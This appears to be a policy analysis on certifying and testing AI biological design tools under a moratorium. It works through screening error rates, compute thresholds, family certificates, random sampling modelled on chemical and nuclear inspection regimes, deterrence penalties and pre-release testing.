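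In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues describe a score that accounts for how useful a tool's abilities would be for misuse, how mature the tool is and how easily people can get it. They also mapped the tools onto a chain of steps that could lead to harm.

The researchers rated 13 of the 57 tools red, which means they recommend action, and 15 amber, which means case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools are open source, so at least eight of them can no longer be recalled.

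Sorting models this way saves a lot of work. At the middle estimate of 9 person-weeks per model without inspectors, fully testing all 1,131 tools would take 226 person-years, while testing only the red and amber ones would take less than six.

But the index cannot show how many dangerous tools it missed, because the other 1,074 have no score. If none of them would be rated red, red tools would make up 1.1% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since the researchers chose the 57 for being advanced, and older or simpler tools can still be dangerous.

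Availability is also an awkward basis for a certificate. A model that only approved scientists can use presumably scores lower than the same model on a public website. If its developer later published the weights, the model would need a new rating even though its abilities had not changed.

Manlangit and colleagues point out that the researchers do not disclose which tools they scored. This avoids giving would-be attackers a list of tools to look for. A licensing regulator could also keep its ratings from the public, but it would have to tell each applicant its tier and the reasons for it.

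Ratings like these go out of date quickly. According to Zakaria, most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore building an observatory, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, that will update the assessments continuously. It will eventually search the web for new tools. A language model specialised in the field will use their technical descriptions to make a first estimate of risk and prioritise tools for expert review. The public will see summaries, while trusted government users will get the details.

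Reading model descriptions takes little effort, but few developers of biological models report any risk assessment. A regulator would have better material, because the draft agreement gives it the training code and data.

The observatory will also include a calculator that estimates a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans its developer enters. RAND specifies that the calculator will not function as a safety certificate, which seems right because the developer supplies all the answers and nobody tests the model. A regulator could use a similar calculator as an application form if its staff checked the answers before clearing a developer.

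### What a first screen saves and misses

Suppose developers submit 1,200 models in a year and 12 of them are not narrow. A quick first screen catches 90% of those 12 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 1,188. It sends about 11 of the 12 to full testing, along with about 119 narrow models, and misses about one.

In general, with *N* models, of which a share *p* are not narrow, a screen that catches a share *s* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest gives:

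full tests = *N* × [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

models missed = *N* × *p* × (1 − *s*)

The next table varies the assumptions. It allows half a person-week to screen each model and 9 person-weeks for each full test, without inspectors.

| Screen | Not narrow, out of 1,200 | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Full tests | Missed | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, test everything | 12 | 100% | 100% | 1,200 | 0 | 240 |
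| Basic example | 12 | 90% | 10% | 130 | 1.2 | 39 |
| Cautious | 12 | 99% | 30% | 368 | 0.1 | 87 |
| Lenient | 12 | 70% | 5% | 68 | 3.6 | 27 |
| Poor | 12 | 50% | 10% | 125 | 6 | 38 |
| More models that are not narrow | 60 | 90% | 10% | 168 | 6 | 47 |

Applying the basic screen to all 2,550 certificates a year in the widest scenario would cut casework staff by five sixths, from 510 people to about 84. If casework again made up a fifth of all labour, the regulator would employ about 420 people and spend $140 million a year.

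Moving from the basic screen to the cautious one would catch about one more model each year but require 48 more people, at a cost of about $16 million. That is worth the money if the model could help someone start a pandemic, but not if it is a chemistry model that can also write mediocre essays. The regulator should therefore screen more cautiously in hazardous fields than in harmless ones.

The poor screen is the most worrying because it misses half of the models that are not narrow, yet leads to almost as many full tests as the basic screen. The numbers are similar because most of the models that either screen flags are false alarms. A regulator could therefore use the poor screen for years without noticing the problem from its workload. To measure how many models the screen misses, the regulator would have to test some of the cleared models at random.

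Full tests also miss some models that are not narrow, so the table overstates the advantage of testing every model. If a full test detects 80% of them, testing all 1,200 models would find 9.6 of the 12, and screening first would find 8.6. Sorting would therefore miss one more model a year, fewer than the 2.4 that full tests would miss even if every model were tested.

Some years would also be worse than the average. If the screen had an independent 10% chance of missing each of the 12, it would miss none in 28% of years and three or more in 11%. In practice the chances would not be independent. If eight of the 12 were small virus models and the screen measured only compute, it would miss all eight.

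This is also why it helps to combine different rules. Two rules that each catch 70% of the models that are not narrow and wrongly flag 5% of the narrow ones would together catch 91% and wrongly flag just under 10%, if their errors are independent. A rule about output and a rule about training data might come close to this, but two compute thresholds would not, because they would tend to miss the same models.

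Nobody seems to have measured how accurate any of these rules is, so the 90% and 10% are illustrative. The share of models that are not narrow is also a guess, although it is similar to the 1.1% of tools rated red in RAND's list.

### Small models and compute lines

Compute is a poor basis for clearing biological models, which, Epoch AI cautions, depend more on data. Halstead adds in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that biological tools differ so much that two with the same training compute may pose very different risks. If, in the worst case, compute were unrelated to danger, a rule that flagged the largest 3.5% of models (the estimated share above 10^22 FLOP) would test 42 of the 1,200 and catch on average fewer than one of the 12.

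Lowering the compute threshold for biological models would not solve this. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that specialised biological tools take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. But if the number of models above the threshold rises sixfold with each tenfold cut, a threshold of 10^20 FLOP would cover more biological models than developers publish in a year, and the regulator would again have to examine nearly every model.

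A better answer is to use compute only to add scrutiny. A large training run would always get a closer look, but a small run meant to design viruses would not be cleared just because it was small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy to define when a risky activity may go ahead.

Governments could decide which small models need attention by regularly reviewing the scientific literature, as Halstead proposes. Officials would list dangerous abilities and look for published evidence that existing tools have them. This is cheaper than testing, and safer, because a tester who gets a tool to design a new virus has created the danger the test was meant to prevent. Officials could use the review to identify which kinds of tool belong in the top tier, but not to learn what a model will do before it is trained.

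### Designing around the rules

Any published threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. To avoid review, they could stop training at 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP, split the work into two runs or train a small model on the output of a large one. Stopping slightly short does little harm, because a model at 99% of the threshold is about as dangerous as one at 101%. Training on a larger model's output is worse, because it can make the small model much more capable than is usual for its training compute.

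Careful accounting would close some of these routes. Under Aguirre's rules, a small model's training compute includes that of any larger model that supplied its training data, and a fine-tuned model's training compute includes that of its base model. The regulator could also set the compute threshold lower than it thinks necessary. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests a roughly tenfold safety margin to allow for later improvements to finished models. Under the draft agreement, a margin of that size would mean about six times as many applications.

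Spot checks would make evasion riskier, because a developer just below the threshold could still face a full test. Regulators can also reserve the right to make exceptions. The European Commission may designate a model as a systemic risk even below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A similar power would let a moratorium's regulator require a full test of a suspicious model without changing the threshold for everyone.

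*Training Compute Thresholds* describes two ways to change the threshold over time. Officials can revise a fixed number, or the law can tie the threshold to the largest model in existence, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that model's compute. The automatic method would fail during a moratorium. Better algorithms would make small models more capable, so the threshold would need to fall, but it would stay fixed because the largest model would stay the same size.

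Officials would therefore have to revise the threshold themselves, and *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends considering this at least every couple of months. Frequent changes would make it harder to design models to avoid the threshold, but a university group could find that a project it had planned as exempt needed approval by the time it started. A fair rule would apply the threshold in force when the developer registered the project.

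### Narrow tools and general agents

A model can also become more dangerous because of what people connect it to. Halstead notes that scientific novices have been unlikely to use biological tools successfully because they lack knowledge of biology and programming skills, but that a general AI system could choose the right tool, run it and explain the results. Zakaria warns that rigid categories miss such risks at the boundaries between kinds of AI. The draft agreement lets people keep using existing models, so capable agents would still be available during the moratorium.

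Testing every model separately would miss this danger too, unless evaluators gave each model to an agent and tested the pair. That would be too expensive for thousands of models but feasible for the few in the top tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would also raise a system's tier if it can act for long periods with delegated authority or acquire resources, even if its other abilities suggest a lower tier. This rule would cover a protein model and an agent sold as one product, but not a pair that a user combined.

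### Certificates for whole families

Certification by family would save the most work where many models share a base, as about a fifth of the biology models do. The European Commission already uses a form of it. It treats everything a developer does to its own model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model. Anyone else who modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The suggested test is whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute.

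The relative limit is meant to treat large and small models equally, since the same change takes more compute on a larger model. But it gives some odd results when applied to science.

| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | A third of it (FLOP) | Approximate H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT | 1.1 × 10^20 | 3.7 × 10^19 | 10 |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^23 | 205,000 |

A student could cross the limit for DNABERT in an afternoon with a few chips. Evo 2's limit is above the 10^23 FLOP that the draft agreement allows for post-training, so no legal derivative could reach it. Yet the genomic elicitation runs by Wei and colleagues took at most 28.9 H100-hours, about 0.005% of Evo 2's training compute. A derivative could therefore gain a dangerous ability with far less compute than the rule allows. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* takes the opposite extreme, holding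 that an evaluation of an open model does not transfer to any modified copy.

A rule based on data would be safer than one based on compute. The certificate could list the kinds of data, outputs and tasks it covers, and a derivative that went beyond the list would need its own review.

Screening every derivative would also take little labour. If a fifth of the 1,200 models in the example are derivatives, a quick screen of all 240 would take less than three person-years. Letting derivatives skip full testing already saves a great deal of labour. Letting them skip the screen as well would save very little more, and the regulator would lose its chance to notice a change in the training data.

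Certification works only for people who apply. Someone who secretly fine-tunes an open model on dangerous data would not ask for a certificate under any system, so the regulator's best opportunity is when the base model is first released. Evaluators could fine-tune the base model on the data its developers left out and see which abilities appear. The elicitation in the middle estimate would cost about $360 in compute, which is small for a base model that dozens of other models may be built on.

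## What would be lost by testing only a sample?

A regulator that had no sorting rules, or did not trust them, could pick models at random for full testing and clear the rest on their developers' declarations. Testing 120 of 1,200 models at 9 person-weeks each would take 24 casework staff, compared with 240 to test them all and 39 for the basic first screen alone in the tiered system.

Testing a sample has three purposes: to estimate how many declarations are wrong, to deter developers from making false ones, and to catch particular models that are not narrow. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* has a similar list for AI agreements in general, with "building confidence" in place of estimation. A small sample helps somewhat with estimation and deterrence, but it catches very few of the models that matter.

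### The chance of drawing a model that is not narrow

Suppose developers submit *N* models, *K* of them are not narrow, and the regulator tests *n*, with every model equally likely to be drawn. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the *K* is:

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. When *K* is small, the result is close to 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*, which is easier to work out by hand. With 120 tests and three such models, it gives 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%.

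| Not narrow, out of 1,200 | Chance that 120 tests include at least one | Average number included | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 1,140 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.3 | 758 |
| 12 | 72% | 1.2 | 264 |
| 60 | 99.8% | 6 | 57 |

The 72% for twelve models is the chance of finding at least one of them. On average, the sample would include only 1.2 of the twelve, and the other 10.8 would be certified. If the basic first screen worked as assumed, it would catch 10.8 and miss 1.2, with only ten more full tests.

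The number of tests needed depends much more on how many models are not narrow than on how many models developers submit. If 1% of the 2,550 models in the widest scenario were not narrow, the regulator would need about 280 tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, only slightly more than the 264 needed for 1,200 models. But if just one of the 120 monitored runs were not narrow, the regulator would have to test 114 of them for the same chance of finding it. Sampling therefore saves a lot of work with thousands of small models but almost none with a hundred large ones.

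### What a clean sample proves

If all 120 tested models turn out to be narrow, the regulator still cannot conclude that the rest are. Inspectors of plant shipments have the same problem with pests. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) states that sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that infestation is below some level, with a known degree of confidence.

The rule of three gives that level quickly. If a share *p* of all models is not narrow, the chance that *n* tested models all pass is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

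highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 120 clean results, this limit is 2.5%, or 30 of the 1,200 models. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 28, because the regulator has tested a tenth of the group. So even if every test in a year came back clean, there could still be more than twice as many wrong certificates as the twelve assumed above.

Clean results from several years can be combined if the rate stays the same. At 120 tests a year, three years would give 360 tests and an upper limit on the rate of about 0.8%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take 3,000 clean tests, or 25 years.

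The rate would also remain uncertain if the sample contained a few violations. If two of the 120 sampled models were not narrow, the best estimate would be 1.7%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.2% to 5.9%, or 2 to 70 models across all models. A regulator could rule out that most declarations were false, but it couldn't tell whether a change in the rules had helped.

### Tests that miss violations

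All these figures assume that a full test always detects a model that is not narrow. Nuclear inspectors treat detection as a separate question, and the abstract of *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* distinguishes the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability of identifying it once selected. According to NAPPO, international guidance on plant inspection also includes the "efficacy of detection" among the parameters of a sampling plan.

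For one model, the two probabilities multiply:

chance of detection = chance of being tested × chance that the test succeeds

If a test detects a model that is not narrow 80% of the time, a 10% sample gives each such model an 8% chance of being found. With twelve such models, the chance of finding at least one falls from 72% with a perfect test to about 63%, and the average number found falls from 1.2 to just under one. If the test detects them only half the time, the chance of finding at least one is 46%. After 120 clean results, the upper limit on the share of models that are not narrow is also higher, at about 3.1% for the 80% test compared with 2.5% for a perfect one.

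If only one of the 1,200 models is dangerous and the test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, even testing all of them gives only an 80% chance of detection, so no sample can reach 95%. A regulator in that position would do better to spend its next person-week on elicitation than on sampling more models.

### When does the threat of a test deter?

A developer who knows that a model is not narrow, and cares only about the expected outcome, will refrain from a false declaration if:

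chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If the chance of detection is 8%, the penalty has to be more than 12.5 times the gain. The next table uses invented gains to show the scale of the problem.

| Applicant | Gain from cheating | Penalty needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| University group | $100,000 | $1.25 million |
| Start-up | $100 million | $1.25 billion |
| Large AI company | $10 billion | $125 billion |

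Few university groups could pay a $1.25 million fine, but they could be barred from public grants, shared computers and journals for five years. Academics depend on these, and losing them could easily end a career. Their gain from cheating is also small, usually a publication. Random tests would probably deter most of them, provided they believed the regulator would carry out the threat.

A start-up is harder to deter because it cannot lose more than it owns. If its investors would otherwise lose their money, a billion-dollar fine is no worse for them than a ten-million-dollar one. Large companies can pay more, but a moratorium would also raise their gain, since a general model would be worth more when competitors could not legally train one. Criminal liability for executives would help. The simplest remedy is to test all larger models from every company, because if a model is certain to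 be tested and the test succeeds 80% of the time, the penalty has to be only 1.25 times the gain.

Companies that cheat repeatedly are more likely to be caught. If a company made ten false declarations, each with an independent 8% chance of detection, the regulator would have a 57% chance of finding at least one. Insiders may also expose violations, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection, along with audits and technical checks in software and hardware, as a way to verify what AI developers do. If whistleblowers independently exposed 30% of deliberate violations, the total chance of detection would rise from 8% to 36%, and the penalty needed to deter cheating would fall from 12.5 to 2.8 times the gain. Protecting whistleblowers might cost much less than quadrupling the number of tests.

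The formula is of little help for states. A government that expects a decisive military advantage may not put a value on it, and the penalty depends on whether other governments are willing to act. The record of existing treaties is mixed at best. The EU's statement on nuclear safeguards in 2025 (EU, 2026) notes that inspectors could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, because Iran did not cooperate. The violation was public knowledge, but it continued.

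### Developers who do not know

Deterrence works only on people who know they are cheating. A team may believe that its protein model does only one thing and not discover for months, if ever, that it can also do another, so no penalty would change what the team declares.

Suppose that nine of the twelve models come from developers who mistakenly believe their models are narrow, and three from developers who are lying. If the threat of testing deterred all three liars, nine models would remain. Testing a 10% sample with a test that detects 80% of models that are not narrow would find 0.7 of them on average, so the regulator would still certify more than eight of the nine.

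Liability for carelessness could prompt developers to test their own models, which few of them do now. But heavy penalties for honest mistakes would be hard to defend while the definition of "narrow" is disputed. They might also discourage harmless groups from applying, or lead developers not to report an unexpected ability they found. A better rule might waive the penalty for anyone who reports one promptly.

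### How chemical weapons inspectors choose sites

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspected a sample of factories for more than two decades. States declare the sites that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of them to check the declarations. UK government (2016) guidance for site operators describes the process as a way to build confidence and deter violations.

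The chemicals are in three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 chemicals have some, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Most sites belong to a fourth group, which makes other organic chemicals but might be able to make materials for weapons. The figures for 2024 come from OPCW (2025).

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector-days per visit |
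|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other chemical production | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |
| **Total** | **5,072** | **200** | **4%** | **11** |

Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" that year, though 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention and 108 led to requests for more information in declarations. They again carried out 200 inspections in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The plan is 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned that poor security, travel costs and restrictions in some countries might prevent them from completing the 2026 plan.

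For the fourth group, the OPCW uses a weighted lottery. When these inspections began in 2000, every state had an equal chance of selection, and staff then picked a site within it. Since 2008 the chance has depended on the number of sites in a state and on how relevant they are to chemical weapons, as Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, explain. The current formula for relevance is in the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011):

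score = *N*^1.5 × *M* × *G* × *P* × *A*

*N* is the number of relevant plants on the site. *M* is 3 for an output of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year and 1 otherwise. *G* is 1, 3 or 7 depending on the type of product, and *P* is 7 if any plant makes a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. If inspectors have visited in the past ten years, *A* is the number of years since the visit divided by ten. Otherwise it is 1.

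A site with four plants, medium output and the highest values of *G* and *P* would score 8 × 3 × 7 × 7, or 1,176. A small site with one plant and none of these features would score 1. Staff can calculate the score from the declarations alone.

The OPCW then divides each state's uninspected sites into three equal pools by score. Of the inspections reserved for new sites, 85% go to the top pool, 10% to the middle and 5% to the bottom. The stated reason for including the lower pools is to balance targeting with deterrence. Some inspections are repeat visits (20% in 2015, according to Gulay and Forman), so passing once does not free an operator from further checks. An AI regulator would need a similar rule for updated models.

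Geography has a large effect too. Half of a site's chance of inspection comes from a formula that gives each state one point plus half the square root of its number of sites in the pool. A state with 100 sites gets 6 points and a state with 4 gets 2, so on this half, each site in the smaller state is about eight times as likely to be chosen. No state can receive more than 20 inspections a year of Schedule 3 and other production sites. These rules keep the burden on large countries tolerable, but they would suit AI badly, because the United States and China produce more than half of the published biological models and each of those models would get the least scrutiny.

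At 137 inspections a year, the average site in the fourth group would wait 32 years for a visit. A wait that long is less unreasonable for factories than for models. A factory that makes something illegal usually has to keep operating, so inspectors can return, but a developer can release a model in an afternoon.

The lottery also covers only the sites that states declare, so it cannot find undeclared ones. In January 2016 the OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons Syria had declared. But it could never confirm that the declaration was complete, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), and it later found that the Syrian government had tried to mislead it. By March 2026, with a new government in Damascus, the OPCW thought more than 100 locations might have been involved in the weapons programme.

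The treaty lets any member with such suspicions demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, which only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop. As of October 2025, no state had asked for one. The same could easily happen under an AI treaty, since accusing a rival is diplomatically risky and being wrong is embarrassing.

### How nuclear inspectors set sample sizes

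The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects much more intensively. It reports that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of more than two for each. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 verification activities in 191 states for 2025, along with nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. The cameras and seals help inspectors tell whether anyone has touched the nuclear material between visits.

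Sampling comes in when inspectors reach a store with hundreds of containers and cannot measure them all. They start from the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which somebody could make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. They work out how many containers a thief would have to empty to get that much, and measure enough to have a good chance of finding at least one of those. The usual approximate formula is:

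*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of containers, *D* is the number a thief would have to empty and *β* is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact calculation reduces the sample by at most three items in all relevant cases. For the example above of twelve models out of 1,200, the formula gives 266 tests and the exact number is 264.

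A sample can be small only when a violation involves many items. Suppose a thief wants eight kilograms of plutonium from a store of 200 containers, and inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing the theft. If each container holds half a kilogram, the thief needs 16 of them, and inspectors have to measure only 27. If each holds two kilograms, the thief needs four, and inspectors have to measure 88.

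The IAEA's logic carries over to AI, but it leads to testing nearly every model when a single one could help someone start a pandemic. *D* is then 1, and with a 5% chance of a miss, the formula gives a sample of 95% of all models. This is why the first row of the earlier table lists 1,140 tests.

Differences between items make this worse. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the assumption that all containers in a group hold the same mass. If they don't, a thief can take fewer containers by choosing the fullest, so a sample size based on the average may be too small. AI models vary far more in how dangerous they are than containers of plutonium vary in mass.

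Nuclear inspectors also have some time to act. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to a letter to Iran quoted by the IAEA (2025). During that month the uranium is still a physical object in one place, and a government might recover it. Evo 2's 40 billion parameters take up about 80 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second can copy them in about 11 minutes. After that there may be thousands of copies, and destroying the original would not remove them.

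### Uniform and risk-weighted sampling

An AI regulator could copy the OPCW and sort models into three pools. With 1,200 models and 120 tests, each pool would have 400 models, and the regulator would run 102 tests in the top pool, 12 in the middle and 6 in the bottom. A model's chance of being tested would be 25.5% in the top pool, 3% in the middle and 1.5% in the bottom. Whether this beats a uniform draw depends on how accurate the score is.

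| Where the 12 models that are not narrow are | Included in a uniform sample | Included in a weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in the top pool, 2 in the middle, 1 at the bottom | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 in each pool | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 in the top pool, 2 in the middle, 9 at the bottom | 1.2 | 0.5 |

A good score doubles the number of finds, and a useless one doesn't reduce it on average. The result in the last row could occur if developers learned the formula and designed their applications to score low. A developer who got into the bottom pool would face a penalty only 1.5% of the time, even with perfect tests, so the penalty would have to be 67 times the gain to deter them. Weighting strengthens deterrence for models that look dangerous but nearly removes it for the rest.

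Weighting also makes the overall rate harder to measure. The regulator has to adjust for the unequal chances of selection, and it learns very little about the bottom pool, where six clean results would be compatible with a violation rate of almost 40%.

If sorting works at all, testing every model that looks risky and a random sample of the rest is more effective. The sample then serves as a check on the sorting, but a slow one. Suppose that the screen had missed six models among the 1,075 it cleared, as the poor screen did in the tiered system, and that the regulator tested 60 of the 1,075 each year, which would require 12 more staff. The regulator would have a 29% chance of drawing at least one of the six in any year, and an 82% chance over five years.

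### Testing before or after release

Testing models after release delays nobody. It also lets evaluators concentrate on the models that people use and follow up on what users have discovered. For a model that stays on its developer's own computers, a late test may be good enough, because the regulator can order the developer to shut the model down.

If a model with open weights fails a test after release, the failure can lead to a penalty, a refusal to certify derivatives and better rules for the next applicant, but the released weights cannot be recalled. This matters mainly for models that could cause serious harm, on their own or with an agent's help.

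Testing before release need not hold up every model. If the sampled models wait eight weeks and the others wait only for the draw, a 10% sample adds an average of 0.8 weeks per model. A developer who learned before training that its model would not be tested could cheat without risk, so the regulator should draw the sample only after training has ended and the developer has registered a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished weights. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It would serve part of the purpose of the IAEA's seals by letting anyone check that the released model is the one the developer registered.

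The regulator could also test every model due for open release, which cannot be undone, instead of choosing among them by lot. Epoch AI found open weights for about 23% of the models in its biology database. At that rate, 276 of the 1,200 models would be openly released, and testing them all beforehand would take about 55 casework staff. If the twelve models that are not narrow were spread evenly, between two and three would be among the 276, and tests that succeed 80% of the time would stop an average of 2.2 of them. A uniform sample of 276 from all 1,200 models would stop an average of only 0.5 of them before release.

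Such a rule would give developers a reason to call a model closed and publish its weights later. To prevent this, a closed model's certificate would have to end if its developer released the weights, and anyone who wanted to publish them would have to apply again and wait for the test.
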